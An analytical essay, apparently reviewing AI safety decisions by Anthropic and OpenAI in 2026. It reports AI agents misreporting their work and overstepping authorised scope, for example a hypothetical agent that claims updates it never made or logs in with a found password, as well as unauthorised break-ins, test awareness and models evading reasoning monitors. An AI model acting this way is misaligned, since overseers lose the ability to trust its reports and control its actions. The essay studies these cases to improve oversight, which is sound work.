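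Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is more sceptical of the whole sequence. It asks why Anthropic released Fable 5 if the underlying model was so dangerous, and why the company then resisted a government that wanted to restrict it. The filters are a reasonable answer to the first question if they work. But outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's safeguards improved enough in 18 days or the company became more willing to accept the risk. Its product team had wanted to release the model as soon as it could do so safely, and a company under commercial pressure has reasons to decide early that a release is safe.

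### Loosening the filters

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filters, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The model was as capable as before, but the company had become better at separating everyday questions from dangerous ones. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company, retrained it on new examples, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and research-level requests.

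Anthropic chose the broad filter at launch because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Mistakes are also easier to discover when the filter starts out broad, because users who are wrongly blocked are likely to complain, whereas an attacker who gets past a filter that is too narrow won't report it.

Later that summer, Anthropic also loosened its hacking filters with a new version of the model, Fable 5.1. It expected the filters to intervene about 60% less often per session for users of its programming tool.

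| Request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday medical or school biology question | Usually sent to a weaker model | Usually answered |
| Virology, toxicology or molecular design | Sent to a weaker model | Sent to a weaker model |
| Finding flaws in source code | Sent to a weaker model | Answered |
| Writing exploits or testing a network's defences by attacking it | Sent to a weaker model | Sent to a weaker model |

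Vetted professionals can apply for Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions for their kind of work.

The new hacking rules fit Epoch's findings quite well. They allow users to find flaws, which older models could already do well, but block them from writing exploits, where Mythos Preview had made its clearest advance. However, an attacker could find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and write the exploit with another company's model, which tests of Fable 5.1 alone would not detect.

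Both announcements give figures for how much less often the filters interfere, but not for how many harmful requests they now miss. Suppose the old biology filter missed one harmful request in 1,000 and the new one misses one in 100. Ten times as many harmful requests would get through, and the 85% figure would be the same. A developer that loosens a filter should publish both numbers, or at least give them to an outside reviewer.

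### Whether limited access bought useful time

Restricting Mythos Preview was meant to give defenders time to fix their software before attackers had a model as good. If the best other models stayed on the trend Epoch measured, they would reach Mythos Preview's level about seven months after April, or around November 2026. Epoch's interval for that date runs from July 2026 to May 2027. Attackers might have to wait longer for an open model of that quality, which they could run without filters. They might also get access sooner through a leak, as a few contractors did when they used a stolen key to reach Mythos Preview.

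Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The programme later took in about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Anthropic's separate search of open-source projects has the best public records. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures for reports and fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives a later count, made when the project was almost five months old.

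| Open-source flaws | 22 May | Almost five months in |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last cell has two figures because Anthropic's detailed list showed 202 fixes while its summary dashboard showed 421. Even the higher figure implies only about 100 fixes a month since May, when Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the flaws would prove real and serious. Fixing those would take about three years at that pace, even if maintainers fixed nothing else.

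That estimate may be too high. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Many of the remaining findings are minor and some are false alarms, so the share of findings fixed makes the programme look worse than it was. The main bottleneck was the human work of confirming each flaw, reporting it and writing a fix. Several maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

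Companies that own their code fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla made 271 fixes to a single browser, more than the 202 open-source fixes on Anthropic's list. But companies also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could use. Some of the benefit therefore came from organisations paying attention and spending money, which they could have done without exclusive access to a stronger model.

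The number of fixes also doesn't show how many attacks they prevented. A fix helps only if users install it, and only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw. Eighteen of the flaws on Anthropic's list had a fix before the company reported them, which is some evidence that other people find the same flaws. Attackers could presumably find them too, which makes early fixes more valuable.

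For a direct test, researchers could give a newer model the April and current versions of the same program, with a realistic attacker's budget. If the model wrote 40 working exploits for the old version and 25 for the new one, the changes since April would have reduced the number of exploits available to that attacker by about 38%. To isolate the effect of limited access, the researchers would also have to estimate how much of that reduction defenders would have achieved anyway using public models.

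Records of real break-ins would be more convincing but harder to interpret. The additional attacks in the autumn relied largely on familiar weaknesses, so they are weak evidence of whether finding unknown ones early was worthwhile. Comparing Glasswing members with other organisations would also be misleading, because Anthropic chose members that already had strong security teams. A fairer comparison would use organisations that all wanted access but got it at different times, ideally in random order. Anthropic could arrange this through the three access tiers it opened to applications from security teams in October.

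## Releases delayed or cancelled

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, although it was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company slowed the release to add safety tests and kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The problem was how the model behaved when doing everyday work for ordinary users, so restricting access to a few abilities would not have solved it.

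### GPT-6.1 Astra

In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff wrote that the model was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse than Astra at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

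The two faults are more dangerous together. Suppose a user asks an agent to update customer records, but the agent lacks access. An agent with the first fault might leave the records unchanged and report that it had updated them. An agent with the second might log in with a password it found in somebody's email. An agent with both might use the password and not mention it, so nobody would know there was anything to correct.

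Both findings are about propensity. Capability alone would not have led to the same decision, since GPT-6 Astra had crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking and still went on sale. Capability did add to the risk, because a more persistent agent has more chances to overstep. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent.

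Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when it runs into difficulty. An agent that stops to ask at every obstacle isn't much use. But OpenAI's previous model suggests that the trade-off can be improved. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. So GPT-6.1 Astra's extra persistence need not have made it worse at staying within scope.

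#### The missing scores

OpenAI does not appear to have published any scores for GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders know that it did worse than its predecessor, but not by how much. Going beyond its target in either 1% or 40% of attempts on the same test would be a regression from its predecessor's 0%.

GPT-6 Astra's results would make a useful baseline for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company also ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its staff's programming tasks, and that the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the scope test and this simulation would have shown the size of the problem and revealed little that could help an attacker. Readers would also need to know which version of each test OpenAI used. The change log of GPT-6 Astra's system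 card (OpenAI, 2026) records that the company updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, six days before the cancellation, and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions.

Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI has not made clear what the bar is. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework concern capabilities, and neither of the two faults is a capability. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, said that the company had not publicly stated what staying within scope means. Barez welcomed the decision but wants independent oversight, so that such choices don't depend entirely on a company's voluntary process.

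Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that people debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair about the company's duty, but car brakes have to meet published standards, and AI agents have no equivalent. Every current agent probably oversteps occasionally, so a company needs to decide how often is too often. Baronchelli also said that the public information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm, and that testing agents one at a time can miss behaviour that appears only in groups. A model could pass a scope test alone and fail it when hundreds of copies work together, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

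### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

Beaumont called the September decision a delay, and Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model might still appear later. Instead, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the new model's system card in detail in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
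|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Released 3 September | Cancelled 28 September | Released 17 November |
| Alignment tests | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Worse than GPT-6 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests |
| Honest reporting | The baseline for both later models | Less honest about its actions | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
| Signs of recognising tests | Already common | No public result | More than GPT-6 Astra |
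| Monitoring of its written reasoning | Harder than for GPT-5.6 Sol | No public result | Better than GPT-6 Astra at evading it in some tests |

The third row is surprising because OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for failing to report honestly, and GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on one measure of honest reporting. GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions may have been rarer or less serious than GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, or OpenAI may have expected its safeguards to make up for them. Without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model improved enough or OpenAI changed its standard.

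OpenAI justified releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on the grounds that it behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work, and that the company had applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The model needed those safeguards because it met the Critical threshold for hacking and the High threshold for biology. It was also the first model OpenAI released to the public that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. After testing showed that the new models were easier to jailbreak, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, which Mowshowitz considers a partial fix.

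The first part of the case compares the new model's safety with an older model's, as developers do for capabilities, so it depends on how safe the older model was. Transformer criticised OpenAI for calling GPT-6 Astra the world's most aligned model when it was much harder to monitor than earlier models and unusually aware of being tested. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could sometimes evade monitors, though mostly in tests where the company had told it to try.

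Similar scores can also hide a decline if the newer model recognises more tests. Suppose a model oversteps in 10% of the tasks it believes are real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, it oversteps in 5% of them. A successor that oversteps in 20% of the tasks it believes are real but recognises three quarters of the tests also scores 5%. This example supports Mowshowitz's view that equal scores from a more test-aware model are a sign of decline.

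When the earlier model was cancelled, Barez raised a related worry that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem showed up doesn't necessarily remove the cause. A developer therefore needs evidence that the improvement holds outside those tests. OpenAI could provide some of this evidence by withholding one set of scope tests from everyone who trains the models and running it only before release.

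### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its newest model. Johnson reports that researchers would have six more weeks, until about 11 January, to strengthen the model's safeguards, and that the company would also limit its employees' use of the model. Anthropic thought that without better safeguards, the model was more likely to help malicious users or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Amodei wrote that the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

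The passage of Amodei's essay that Johnson quotes is less specific about which model each restriction covers. It gives two examples of costly delays. Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", in the plural, because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It also delayed full internal deployment of "a frontier model" while it continued testing and improved its monitoring and controls. Amodei describes the second delay in the past tense and doesn't name the model. Johnson may be right to treat both restrictions as applying to the newest model, but the limit on internal use could have begun with an earlier one.

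Anthropic's decision to delay public release therefore depended largely on a test of the safeguards, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its own behaviour. Developers can improve a classifier without changing the model, so a six-week delay is more plausible for Anthropic's problem than it would have been for OpenAI's. A classifier can do much less about a model that takes unauthorised actions while working on a harmless request, and Anthropic was relying on monitoring and limits on use to address that risk.

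Anthropic has given no figure for the classifiers' current failure rate or for the rate it would accept. If it releases the model on schedule in January, outsiders won't know whether the classifiers met a fixed standard or the company decided that six weeks was long enough. Anthropic could avoid this by telling an outside evaluator the required catch rate now and having the evaluator confirm in January whether the classifiers meet it.

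### Whether an internal model is safe

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had found models far more powerful than their public ones hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter, so the report is better evidence that these fears exist than of how common they are.

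OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Jain had made a similar point in September, saying that OpenAI wanted development to be safe whether a model stayed inside the company or went to users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

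Withholding a model prevents most misuse by the public. But Anthropic's claim holds for theft and for models that exceed their instructions, since several of the summer's incidents happened during companies' own tests.

How much protection remains depends on how often staff use the model and what it can reach. In Anthropic's test runs with unintended internet access, models got into real systems about once in 47,000 runs. Suppose the same rate held for a new model that employees would run a million times a month and the public 100 million times. There would be about 21 incidents a month inside the company and 2,100 outside. Withholding the model would prevent 99% of the incidents. But an agent inside the company may be able to reach the weights, the training code and the monitoring system. If an average internal incident did 100 times as much damage, withholding the model would prevent only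 half of the total damage. (The usage figures and the factor of 100 are invented.)

The faults that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra would matter at least as much inside the company as outside it. Researchers who use a model to run experiments rely on its reports, so a model that hides failed steps could corrupt the research meant to make its successors safer. It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the cancellation. With GPT-6 Astra, the company had introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use, which is the right point for such a test. Anthropic plans to try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train future ones, according to Johnson.

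A withheld model also gets less outside scrutiny. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 partly because the public was already using the model and there was no credible report of the feared harm. Nobody can collect that kind of evidence about a model that only employees use. This is a drawback of withholding a model, but a poor reason to release one that has failed its tests. A better response is to restrict internal use as well and give outside evaluators access.

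### Other reasons to hold a model back

Bad test results are the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, although a company that withholds a model after such results may have had other reasons too. OpenAI named two specific faults and gave up a launch that was perhaps only days away. The faults also closely resembled its agents' recent behaviour in the real world. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

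Those incidents also gave OpenAI legal and reputational reasons to be careful. If it had released a model that its own researchers had found to be deceptive, anyone the model harmed could have argued that the company knew. This legal risk can make a developer act on bad test results, but it can also discourage a developer from looking for them, because a fault that nobody recorded creates less legal risk.

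The timing is consistent with a concern for reputation. The news came out the day before OpenAI's developer conference and a White House meeting on AI, while the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for a slowdown. However, Ray notes that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal had reported it, which would be unusual for a company seeking credit. But Jain gave the Journal an interview, so the company had at least some influence over how the story appeared.

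OpenAI probably cancelled GPT-6.1 much more readily because it had little to lose. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so OpenAI already had a leading product. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a LessWrong essay written before the cancellation, states that GPT-6.1 already existed and could be trained largely within a week. If so, OpenAI gave up a fairly cheap model that it could soon replace. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

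A cancelled release is weaker evidence that a model was dangerous when the developer loses little by cancelling. In the earlier worked example, releasing a model with safeguards was worth 8 if the model was harmless, and the developer should hold it back if the chance of danger was above 40%. If customers already have a similar model, the new one might be worth only 1.6. With the same possible harm, the cut-off falls to 8%. OpenAI may therefore have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on evidence that would not have led it to cancel a model it badly needed.

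Anthropic seems to have given up more by delaying. Its delay came 13 days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and advertised it as scoring 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. A company mainly concerned with its rivals' timing would have wanted to respond quickly. But six weeks is short, and Johnson writes that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not hold back alone while competitors overtook it. The delay was partly meant to push other developers towards a larger halt, so its length may depend on what they do as well as on the classifiers.

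Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield doubts that voluntary slowdowns accomplish much and wants governments to set enforceable limits. After OpenAI's announcement, Newman-Griffis said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". Barez is more hopeful about agreement among developers but worries that the companies could shape the rules for their own benefit. Both objections apply even if the companies are sincere, because even if OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra purely because of its test results, it could choose differently when the next model is worth more.

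### The decisions nobody hears about

Outsiders learn about a withheld model only if the company discloses it or somebody talks to a reporter. Zeff called the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case, but such cases may be more common and rarely become public. Developers routinely discard versions of a model during training, usually for ordinary reasons such as poor performance. If a version fails a safety test before it has a name or a launch date, they can discard it too without announcing it.

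Companies normally publish system cards only for models they release, so the cards don't solve this. GPT-6.1 Terra is one of the models in the 6.1 series that OpenAI considered safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. The scores of the 6.1 model that OpenAI rejected remain private.

The missing cases can bias conclusions in either direction. Suppose ten models fail a company's final safety tests in a year, and the company cancels five and releases five with extra safeguards, so that half of the failures stop a release. Someone who knows only about two of the cancellations would conclude that a failed test always stops a release, while someone who reads only the system cards of the five released models would conclude that it never does.

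Medical researchers reduce a similar bias by registering trials before they know the results, as Active Site did with its laboratory trial. AI developers could do the same by telling an outside body whenever a model enters its final tests, then reporting the scores and the decision within a fixed period, whether or not they release the model. Evaluators working inside a company could check that it had reported every model. The public version of each report could leave out the model's name and its most sensitive capability results. Even a yearly count of models tested, failed, changed and withheld would show how often tests stop a release, which can't be worked out from two well-publicised cases.
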